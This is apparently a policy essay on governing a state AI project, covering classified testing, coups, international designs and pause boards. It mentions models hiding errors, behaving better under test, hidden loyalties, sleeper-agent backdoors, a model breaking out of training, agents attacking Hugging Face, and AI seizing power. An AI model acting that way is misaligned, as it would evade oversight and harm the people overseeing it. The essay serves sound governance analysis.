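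The evaluator's report then has to reach the team training the next model, which may be in a different compartment. At level 5, nobody is allowed to work across the top compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this rule is especially hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. It would be even harder on people writing a safety case, who must know how the developer trained the model, how well the monitors work and who could tamper with them. A reviewer who can see only one of these cannot tell whether the whole argument is sound.

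The finding might also be wrong, since evaluations can easily fail, for example when the model misunderstands the task or the test has a bug. When a company publishes its method, other researchers can try it on other models and find the error. In a classified project, only another cleared team could repeat the test, and it might share the first team's assumptions and report to the same boss. A false alarm could cause an unnecessary pause, but false reassurance could do much more harm.

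Finally, warnings have to reach the people who need them. Classified systems can send a warning upwards very quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a state project adapt the CRITIC system, which the United States set up in 1959 to bring urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under one hour. But CRITIC delivers messages to a fixed list of top officials. The people who most need to know about a dangerous model may be other developers, or soldiers using it for planning, and someone has to authorize telling them.

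OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack led Anthropic to find incidents of its own. Because the disclosure was public, OpenAI did not have to know which rival had the same problem. If OpenAI had disclosed the hack in a classified report, an official would have had to guess that Anthropic needed to read it.

Companies already withhold information to protect their trade secrets and reputations, and a former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Confidentiality can also make people more candid, because a company may tell an intelligence agency things it would never publish. Classification would replace secrecy that a company can drop whenever it likes with secrecy enforced by criminal penalties.

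### Foreign researchers

Excluding foreign nationals is the simplest security measure and perhaps the most harmful to research. Harris and Harris say that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of the researchers at leading American labs. They argue that the Chinese government uses people's families and finances to turn them into sources. A researcher who is loyal to the project may still be vulnerable to threats against parents in China. Keeping such researchers away from the model weights lowers the risk of theft and arguably protects them too.

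But Harris and Harris include American citizens among those whom China can pressure, so a rule based on nationality would miss some of the risk. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed secrets to the Soviet Union from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Fuchs was a German-born physicist who came with the British team, but Hall was born in New York. A ban on foreigners would have stopped Fuchs but not Hall. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor.

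People who are shut out may also work for a rival. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist it suspected of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. An AI project that dismissed its Chinese researchers could give China experienced staff, including some who know how American safety measures work.

Excluding foreign researchers improves security most when their work involves handling weights and training methods. It helps much less when they study deception in an older or openly published model, so a project could exclude them from the first kind of work and still employ them on the second. They would then study weaker systems than the ones that matter most, but that is better than losing them altogether.

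### What the Chernobyl operators did not know

The Soviet nuclear industry knew about a dangerous flaw in its RBMK reactors for more than two years before one exploded at Chernobyl. The best-known technical account is INSAG-7, which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1992.

A reactor's power depends on how many neutrons go on to split more atoms. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons so they could split atoms, while the cooling water absorbed some of them. When water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power could rise and boil more water. Operators controlled the power with rods that strongly absorb neutrons.

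The flaw was in the control rods, each of which had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. When the rod came back down, the graphite displaced this water before the absorbing part arrived. For the first few seconds, a rod that was supposed to shut the reactor down could increase the power at the bottom of the core. The effect could be severe if nearly all the rods were out and came down together.

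In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant had already damaged fuel and revealed weaknesses in the design. That plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry, and the lessons did not spread properly. In 1983 engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The reactor's chief design organisation wrote to the other RBMK plants that it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. According to INSAG-7, there seems to have been a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

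Chernobyl's operators had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. They understood it as a way to keep the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. On 26 April 1986, during a test at low power, they let the figure fall to about eight. They pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40 a.m., and the reactor exploded within seconds. INSAG-7 does not establish with certainty what began the final surge, but says the rods may well have been decisive.

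In August 1986 Soviet delegates told a meeting in Vienna that the operators were mainly to blame, and the advisory group largely accepted this in its first report. The group didn't shift the emphasis to the design and the industry's poor exchange of safety information until 1992. The remedies were conventional, though. After the accident, engineers kept rods partly inserted, added fixed absorbers and changed the fuel in the remaining RBMKs.

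Secrecy was only one of the causes. The 1983 warning did reach the plants, and the operators also broke rules they knew about. Complacency and a weak regulator mattered a great deal. But secrecy kept the problem from outsiders who might have made up for these failings. If a foreign engineer or a Soviet journalist had read about Ignalina, they could have asked a year later what had happened to the promised restriction.

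The same thing could happen in a state AI project. Evaluators might discover that a model hides errors under certain conditions, and the project might send its users a rule to avoid those conditions without saying why. An officer in a hurry would not know which one of the many rules for using the model must not be broken.

### The classified benchmarks

The June order's tests are a current, small-scale trial of secret safety assessment. The White House withheld the testing framework, and in early August it did not say what the tests measure or when companies would start using them, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. CBS News' *White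 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or confirm that a review took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because Altman mentioned it in an interview.

The government has good reason to classify the test questions, because secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks it can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but points out that secrecy also excludes many cybersecurity professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure, and possibly the uncleared developers of the models themselves. Developers will struggle to fix a model if they learn only that it crossed the threshold, and not which ability put it there.

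The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Nobody outside has identified one so far, but that would be true whether the benchmark worked well or badly.

A dispute over encryption shows the advantages and costs of secrecy more clearly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026; reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The administration asked the labs to pause this work, but it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA has also privately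 "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. The article compares this arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

On 2 December three government bodies confirmed that AI developers had found something that affects the security of some encryption now in use. They did not say which kind of encryption, and judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

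Secrecy probably helped here. The companies told the government early, and a detailed announcement in July might have led hostile intelligence services to pursue the same result. But banks and hospitals, which will have to replace their encryption, lost months of warning. And if one lab ignored the request to pause, its competitors and the public may never find out, so the pause does little to reassure rivals.

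Secret testing is also easiest to defend when the subject is hacking, because a test question can itself be a usable attack. A test of whether a model deceives its supervisors contains nothing so dangerous. If officials extended the NSA's approach to loss of control, most of the justification for accepting the drawbacks of secrecy would no longer apply.

### What could be done about it

One remedy is to give some outsiders security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would judge. Their assessment should catch some technical errors, but it adds time to a review that lasts at most 30 days. The centres also depend on government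 sponsors. JASON, a group of independent scientists with clearances, has advised the US government on secret matters since 1960, but when the Pentagon ended its long-running contract in 2019, the group needed another agency to hire it. Cleared reviewers also can't tell the public what they disagreed about, so they improve decisions more than they increase public trust in them.

Another option is to keep as much safety research as possible unclassified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the protection of weights and of insights as separate choices, and say a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A state project could go further and sort the insights, keeping training recipes and working cyberattacks secret along with the model weights. Methods for detecting deception, designs for monitors and descriptions of failures would be open unless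 an official gave a specific reason to withhold them.

Safety and capability research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, so a rival would want it. Publishing a safety test lets developers train their models to pass it. Researchers outside the secret project would also need models to study, and the ones they could get might not show the failures that appear in the secret model. Officials will tend to classify doubtful cases, because a leak can end a career and an unpublished safety result rarely does. It therefore matters whether findings are published or classified by default, and whether a withheld finding becomes public after a deadline unless someone renews the decision.

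The third remedy is to share failure reports with allies. OpenAI wants democratic countries to set up trusted channels for sharing information and coordinating responses to serious incidents. It also wants companies to remain free to show models to outside evaluators before or during a government review. American practice has recently moved the other way. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, though UK AISI tested Astra before its public release.

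Failure reports should be easier to share than models, because a report can describe what went wrong without including weights or training methods. Nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War formed an association in 1989 to exchange such reports. The reports are confidential to members, which makes operators more willing to admit mistakes but prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone corrected them. The operators were also motivated by the Chernobyl accident, and they were not racing one another to build a weapon.

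## Who would decide how a state's AI is used?

A country could end up with a dictator even if its state AI project guarded its secrets, tested its models properly and stayed ahead of China without an accident. Alignment would not prevent this, and it would make an AI system more useful to the people in charge of it if they wanted to seize power.

### Why refusal matters

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. Staff and protesters delayed them long enough for 190 lawmakers to reach the chamber and vote against martial law, less than three hours after Yoon declared it. Soviet hardliners who tried to take power in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building.

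A ruler who wants to break the law needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to clear the streets, officials have to announce a false election result, and analysts have to read the opposition's messages. Any of them can refuse, tell a journalist or work slowly. Voters also have some power between elections, because the government depends on taxes from their work and a general strike can paralyse the country. A government that controlled the only advanced AI could give much of this work to machines, and would then have less reason to care what soldiers, officials or voters would tolerate.

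Although no AI system can replace an army yet, a ruler only needs AI to replace enough of the people whose refusal would make a plan fail. Many of these people, such as analysts and censors, work at computers.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. They describe three risk factors, which can occur together.

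The first is AI that is loyal to leaders. Human staff have consciences, careers to protect and a duty to obey the law, whereas an AI workforce has whatever loyalties its developers trained into it. A president could order a state project to build systems that obey him without question, then introduce them into one agency after another. He could do this openly, and each step might look like an ordinary way to save money. By the time he gave an illegal order, the people who would have refused it might already have been replaced.

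The second factor is whether the model has a hidden loyalty, meaning that it serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Such a model would do the most damage if the armed forces and the civil service both relied on it. It could also pass the loyalty on to later models, because AI systems help to build their successors. Good test results offer only limited reassurance that a model has no hidden loyalty. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted hidden behaviour in models and found that ordinary safety training could fail to remove it.

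The third factor is exclusive access. A group whose AI was far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy could use it before others had a defence or knew it existed. Internal deployment makes this possible, and secrecy in a state project would make it easier.

The argument depends heavily on how unevenly the technology spreads. Generals, judges and opposition parties can use advanced AI to defend themselves if it arrives gradually and many organisations have it, but not if one project gets far ahead within months. Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and established democracies have rarely fallen to ordinary ones. However, that record depended on the people AI might replace, so it offers less reassurance about coups that use AI.

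A coup could also lead to humans losing control of the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily have people supervise it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

### A president or a chief executive

A chief executive has first access to a company's new models and can influence what they learn, often before anyone outside the company knows they exist. Voters cannot remove him. But he has no army, and a government that discovered his plan to seize power could arrest him. His best chance would probably be a hidden loyalty to him in software the government used, or a lead so large that the government could not respond.

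Unlike the chief executive, a president already commands the armed forces, can declare emergencies and classify information, and can dismiss many of the officials who object. He would only need to stay in office or escape the limits on it, not overthrow the government, and obedient AI might be enough for that.

The case for state control is that a US president faces limits that a company's chief executive does not. Voters can replace him, and the Constitution allows him only two elected terms. Congress controls the government's funding and can impeach him. Judges can rule his orders unlawful, and officials swear an oath to the Constitution. These limits are a large part of why Aschenbrenner would rather trust a government than a start-up with superintelligence. The argument has little force in China, where the courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party.

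Even in the United States, these limits depend on people. Courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, which weakens one deterrent. Elections and courts therefore protect a country best while the government still needs its staff, and they may protect it much less once AI has replaced that staff.

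*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares private, national and allied projects, and ranks a national project first for security but last for resistance to misuse. These are one researcher's judgements, but there is a good reason for the low ranking on misuse. When companies build AI under government supervision, the company can refuse the president and the president can restrain the company. A state project gives both powers to the government. This lowers the risk of misuse by a chief executive but raises the risk of misuse by a head of government, who starts much closer to absolute power.

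*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes keeping AGI development in companies, encouraging people all over the world to buy shares in them, strengthening corporate governance, and creating a government framework for responsible development. This would spread the profits widely and be easier to arrange than a new international body. It would do less to spread control over how the AI is used, because a chief executive with exclusive access to a decisive technology might ignore a shareholders' vote. The design therefore still depends on a government that can restrain the chief executive.

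### Checks on the people in command

A project could publish the rules it trains its models to follow, as some companies already do. Outsiders could then see whether the rules required a model to favour the president or his party, and test whether the model followed them. A president who wanted an AI loyal to him personally would have to defend the idea in public or break the published rules.

This check fails if the rules cover only some of the models. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, but the constitution applies to the company's general-access models, and specialised ones can follow different rules. Officials running a state project would be tempted to classify the rules for its military models, the most important ones here. Training is also imperfect, so a model may not follow the published rules, and anyone who gave a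 model a hidden loyalty would leave it out of them.

AI that refuses unlawful orders could act as a check on the government, as soldiers do when they refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to set rules against AI helping with coups, including in government contracts. But a model may not know when an order is unlawful. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that the CIA's brutal interrogation methods were not torture, and a model that trusted official legal advice would have accepted that conclusion. Plotters could also divide an illegal plan into tasks that each look innocent.

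Refusals can also do harm. A model that wrongly rejected a lawful order in battle could get soldiers killed, a concern that was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. And a model that overruled its commanders whenever it disagreed with their reading of the Constitution would also be escaping human control. A rule that the model refuse only flagrantly illegal orders, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote, and take no further action of its own would avoid most of these problems. But anyone who controls the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the project would also need to prevent a president from ordering that retraining unilaterally.

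Giving the legislature and the courts access to the AI would address exclusive access more directly. Congress could use the project's best model to look for suspicious spending or unexplained use of computing power, and judges could examine the instructions officials gave the model. Belfield recommends strong oversight by both branches, protection for whistleblowers, and a culture of internal debate.

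The executive could respond by giving Congress a weaker model or showing the records to only a few members with clearances. Overseers working in secret can also approve things that would be rejected under public scrutiny. From 2006 a secret court authorised the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Most Americans learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. The secret court's judges had access to the evidence but usually heard only the government's side. Access would be more useful if someone had the job of arguing against the project.

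Keeping more than one developer would prevent a president or chief executive from gaining exclusive access to frontier AI by controlling a single organisation. One developer's models could help check another's for hidden loyalties, and an army that bought from several suppliers would not depend entirely on any one of them. Davidson and colleagues also want no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

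Having several developers offers little protection if they all take orders from the same president, or if one gets far ahead of the others. They might also copy one another's data and tools, which could spread a hidden loyalty from one developer's AI to the others. The biggest drawback of having several developers is the race between them, which a central body with the power to approve large training runs could limit.

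A technical safety board could block a dangerous model, but it might have no authority over a safe model that a president was using illegally. All of these checks also rely on one country's institutions, and the president appoints many of the people who run them. One argument for sharing command with other states is that the president does not appoint their officials.

### Sharing command among states

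Belfield's proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, as its model. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, adapts the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva.

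| Design | Members | Who decides | Who controls the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | The US, democratic allies in Europe and Asia, Canada, Australia and leading companies | The US, after consulting the others | The US holds them; licensed bodies in allied countries may receive copies |
| Intelsat for AGI | Founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can invest | The US has 52% of the votes; major decisions also need allied support | Founders hold encrypted parts, and two-thirds of them must agree to decrypt |
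| CERN for AI | EU and associated European states, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Member governments, through a representative board | The laboratory, with access that could depend on membership tier |

### The allied partnership

Belfield considers giving allies a vote but expects the US government to reject this, because the members might deadlock or outvote it. Instead, it would inform and consult allies, then make the decision itself. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies could use the model through a central service, or licensed companies and public bodies could receive the weights. The project would monitor these recipients to prevent copying and dangerous retraining, much as inspectors track enriched uranium sent to power stations. Eventually the most advanced chips might go only to the partnership,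 which would draw in the remaining frontier developers.

Under this design, a president can consult his allies and then ignore them. Britain and Canada gave scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Belfield answers that allies could leave and withhold things the project needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. A president would also find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if he needed several governments to support it.

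These threats are strongest before the project has its chips and a finished model. Afterwards, the United States could manage without its allies for some time, and Belfield admits that the East Asian ones rely on it for defence against China. The partnership would therefore make abuse easier to notice but give other governments little power to stop it. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. If the partnership used them, each member could veto a training run, but members would still need some way to control what the United States did with the finished model.

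### Intelsat as a model

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the voting rules gave the United States most of the power but not full control. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win at least some European support.

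For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely, but the Americans still needed an ally. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The arrangement was temporary, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

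The proposed AI version would let the United States decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others. The rules for the AI's behaviour would also be meant to keep it from being loyal to any one country or person.

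The requirement for the founders' agreement is essential, but the draft treaty in Forethought's note omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%, with 10% reserved for countries that follow the rules. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to countries and companies, though companies could not vote. If unsold shares did not count, the United States would have about 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77) before the first sale and could make every major decision alone. The note is unfinished, and the gap is easy to fix.

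Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and even good voting rules would not stop a president from sending troops to seize them once the AI was ready. Forethought therefore proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founding countries, if technically feasible, and giving each country's leaders access to kill switches in the data centres. Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one, because a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to use it. The kill switches are meant to protect running models, but soldiers who controlled the building might find a way to disable them.

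In the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader worried that a project with so many members might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and thought this could be reason enough to reject the proposal. Forethought suggests giving only a few founders full technical access, perhaps the English-speaking Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence. That would make leaks less likely but leave fewer countries able to check what the project was doing.

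### A laboratory like CERN

CERN's member states fund machines that no university could afford, and the laboratory has historically focused on fundamental science, as Chatham House notes. Each member state has one vote in its council. For a European AI laboratory, the Centre for Future Generations proposes a board of government representatives and two independent expert boards. One expert board would check that the research served the laboratory's mission, and the other would examine the scaling and deployment of its models. The governments would keep ultimate control. No president could command such a laboratory alone, and no country would dominate it as the United States would dominate the other two projects.

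CERN is a poor template for protecting model weights, however. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results, whereas frontier AI has obvious military uses and a thief can copy its weights. The think tank therefore proposes open programmes with universities and companies, alongside in-house teams for work that needs more security. Tiered membership would keep sensitive technology from some of the countries that joined later.

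Cost is the other serious difficulty. The proposal needs €30–35 billion over its first three years, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The think tank doesn't expect the laboratory to compete with the best American models from its first day. The Centre for Future Generations' *Raise the bar submission* presents RAISE, a European Union initiative on AI for science, as a possible start, but Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

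A wider group of countries might have a better chance. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, without the United States or China. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union about 5%, but 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The group could pool its computers and invite some of those researchers home. It would have no say over how an American president used an American model, but it could prevent the US government from having the only advanced AI if the group's models stayed close to the frontier.

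In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht expects middle powers to fall further behind the frontier than their current lag of about four months. He would rather they supply data centres and advanced manufacturing in return for access to American models. They would probably get better AI sooner that way, but Washington could still cut them off.

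## How could a state project be made able to stop?

A government running its own AI project could stop a dangerous model only if somebody had the authority to halt the work and enough evidence to justify it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, offers the most detailed plan for arranging this. She assumes that AGI would probably be extremely dangerous if a government developed it carelessly, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development or is likely to. Nobody has tried her plan, so the best evidence about how it might work comes from the bodies that oversee American nuclear sites, several of which she used as models.

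### Who would do what

In this plan, technical teams train and test the models, report what they find and write the safety cases. A risk monitoring team estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Auditors check that everyone follows the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. A board of civilian experts then decides whether the work can continue. Congress would give the board this power by law, along with the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have.

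Hastings-Woodhouse wants one team to estimate risks and another to manage them. Managing a risk means deciding how much danger is acceptable in return for some benefit, and someone who has already decided may be tempted to adjust the estimate to fit. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned about this in a 1983 report that dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. But the council did not recommend separate staffs, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate teams, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them in touch.

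The board would rule only on technical safety. Other officials would decide what to use the AI for and how to deal with rival countries. She admits that safety rulings can't be kept fully separate from those decisions, since a board member worried about China may accept more risk.

The technical teams would report regularly, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying abilities. They would also report each time the project's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set amount. In 2025 OpenAI's rules required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The ability level that triggers a report would be well below the pause threshold, so that the board hears about a problem before it has to stop the work.

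### One model, four checkpoints

If the project wanted to train a model with four times the effective compute of its last one, the model would have to pass four checkpoints. At each one, work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. On a five-member board that required four votes, any two members could stop the work.

The first vote comes before pre-training. The technical teams report their plans for the run and how the previous model behaved. There is no new model to test yet, so their safety case has to rest on forecasts of what it will be able to do and on how well the data centre could contain it. The risk monitoring team makes its own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe during the run, and forecasts the risk several steps ahead. Stopping costs the least at this point because the project has not yet paid for the run.

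After pre-training, the technical teams can test the raw model. They report any dangerous abilities and must show, in a second safety case, that post-training will not make the model dangerous, for example by teaching it to deceive its testers. The risk monitoring team can now replace some of its forecasts with measurements. The board votes again, but this time a refusal means setting aside a very expensive model that nobody can use yet.

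The third vote comes before internal deployment. The technical teams report how the finished model performed in its evaluations and argue that staff can use it safely. Their safety case must include an emergency plan in case they are wrong. The risk monitoring team estimates what could go wrong once the model is in use. The board can approve some uses and reject others. For example, it might let the model look for bugs but not help design its successor.

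Auditors would be especially useful at this stage, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a team at Anthropic that looks for ways the company's own alignment methods and evaluations could fail.

The last checkpoint applies each time staff want to give the model a new permission, such as access to another system, more data or more computing power. The technical teams again report and write a safety case, the risk monitoring team estimates the risk, and the board votes. These requests could become so frequent that the board approves them without much thought. Small risks also add up. If each permission carried a 1% chance of disaster and the board approved 20 of them, the total chance would be about 18%. The board therefore needs an estimate of total risk as well as one for each step, and under the proposal the risk monitoring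 team produces both.

A model that does AI research makes all of this harder. If it speeds up development thirtyfold, people might need thirty times as many hours to review the work. She wants a hard limit on how much the project can let its own models speed up development.

### The emergency pause

A model might become dangerous between checkpoints, so Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a way to stop a training run at short notice:

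1. A technical worker, however junior, sees something alarming, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment, and asks a designated colleague to halt the run.
2. The colleague halts it. Senior staff take turns in this role, and whoever is on duty has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
3. Within about an hour, the worker explains the decision to the auditors and the risk monitoring team.
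4. If the threat seems credible, they take it to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
5. The board decides whether to resume training. That takes a supermajority and a new safety case from the technical teams.

The president could also order a halt, for instance during a crisis with a rival country. The order would go through the same designated colleague, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks.

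The plan is a little unclear about whether false alarms have to go to the board. Staff should settle concerns at a lower level where they can, but the technical teams are also supposed to present a safety case to the board before training resumes. If an obvious mistake led to a full hearing, staff would soon hesitate to report anything.

Other industries give junior staff this kind of authority. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Airlines began training junior crew members to challenge their captains after several fatal accidents in the 1970s. But a factory worker usually stops the line over a visible defect that the supervisor can look at. An AI researcher might have only a strange pattern in the test results, and would be interrupting a project that the president considers urgent.

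Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a spy or a hostile employee could use the pause to sabotage the project. A short pause would do little damage. If a run used 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, stopping it for an hour would waste $200,000. A saboteur who did this every day would delay the run by about 4% and soon attract attention. To cause a long delay, a saboteur would have to fool the auditors, the risk monitoring team and eventually the board.

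She also describes a more cautious version, in which workers can only request a pause and the auditors or risk monitors must review the request quickly. This would be enough if dangerous situations take hours to develop, but not if they take minutes. Nobody knows which is more likely, so it seems better to accept the occasional wasted hour. A bigger weakness is that it relies on one designated person, who could be slow, frightened or disloyal. Having two people on duty, either of whom could stop the run, would be safer.

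Halting a training run does not stop copies of earlier models that staff are already using. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, hundreds of them were running at once. The emergency plan for a deployed model would therefore need steps for finding every copy, cutting off its access and shutting it down.

A pause of several months would also need a diplomatic plan. She suggests that the United States tell China it has stopped, share verifiable evidence of the danger if possible, and start negotiating limits for both countries. A separate office would track China's progress, because the people building the AI might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German progress had made them accept too much risk.

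### Advising, ordering and investigating

For the board and the auditors, Hastings-Woodhouse draws on three kinds of existing body, whose legal powers differ a lot.

| Body | What it can do | What happens if the people it oversees disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Inspect nuclear weapons sites and recommend changes | The energy secretary must reply but can refuse |
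| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Make binding rules, and grant or refuse licences for civilian reactors | The operator must obey or appeal |
| Inspectors general | Read an agency's records, subpoena information and report to Congress | The agency can leave the problem unfixed |

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the closest precedent for a body overseeing a state AI project, since it oversees secret government work. The law gives it five seats for respected experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one party. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. The board describes its main product as formal recommendations to the energy secretary.

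The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) can't issue recommendations at the moment. It needs three members for a quorum, and it fell to two when its chair retired in January 2025. It had not been full since before the Covid pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). A second member left when his term ended in October 2025. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, notes that a recent law prevents members from staying on after their terms in most cases. So a president can disable the board without firing anyone, by not nominating replacements. Trump had nominated nobody by October 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

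The staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board kept working, and in October 2025 the board sent the Energy Department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). But after a year without a quorum, the board could offer little more than nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. A campaigners' account on nuclear-news blames both Democratic and Republican administrations for the empty seats (*DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026).

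The board has also had trouble getting information, although the law requires the Energy Department to let it into the department's nuclear sites. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that it could not get unredacted reports, schedules of very hazardous work or operational databases. A safety board for AI would depend even more on records, because inspectors would see less by walking around a data centre.

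The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is closer to what Hastings-Woodhouse wants, because its decisions are binding. Its five commissioners set the rules and make the final decisions in disputes, while nearly 3,000 employees do most of the daily work. An AI board would oversee only one project and could make the important decisions itself.

Inspectors general cannot order anyone to stop, but they can find out what happened. In August 2026 the Energy Department revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and weapons plants and cancelled four more. Three months later, a letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate whether the changes had weakened safety and whether contractors had helped to write them. She could establish whether contractors had a role, but she couldn't restore the old rules.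 An inspector general for an AI project would also need specialists, since few people know both auditing and AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing a special inspector general, as Congress did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

Auditors inside a government also depend on it for money and staff. The Pentagon has an independent office that checks whether new weapons work. In 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office has since taken its public reports offline. An official said adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in them. That may be true, but removing the reports also makes it harder for the public to see which weapons have failed their tests.

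### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exists because Congress decided that the agency promoting nuclear power should not also judge its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947. In 1954 Congress also told it to help private companies build a nuclear power industry and to make sure their reactors were safe, so the commissioners who decided whether reactors were safe enough to build also wanted them to succeed.

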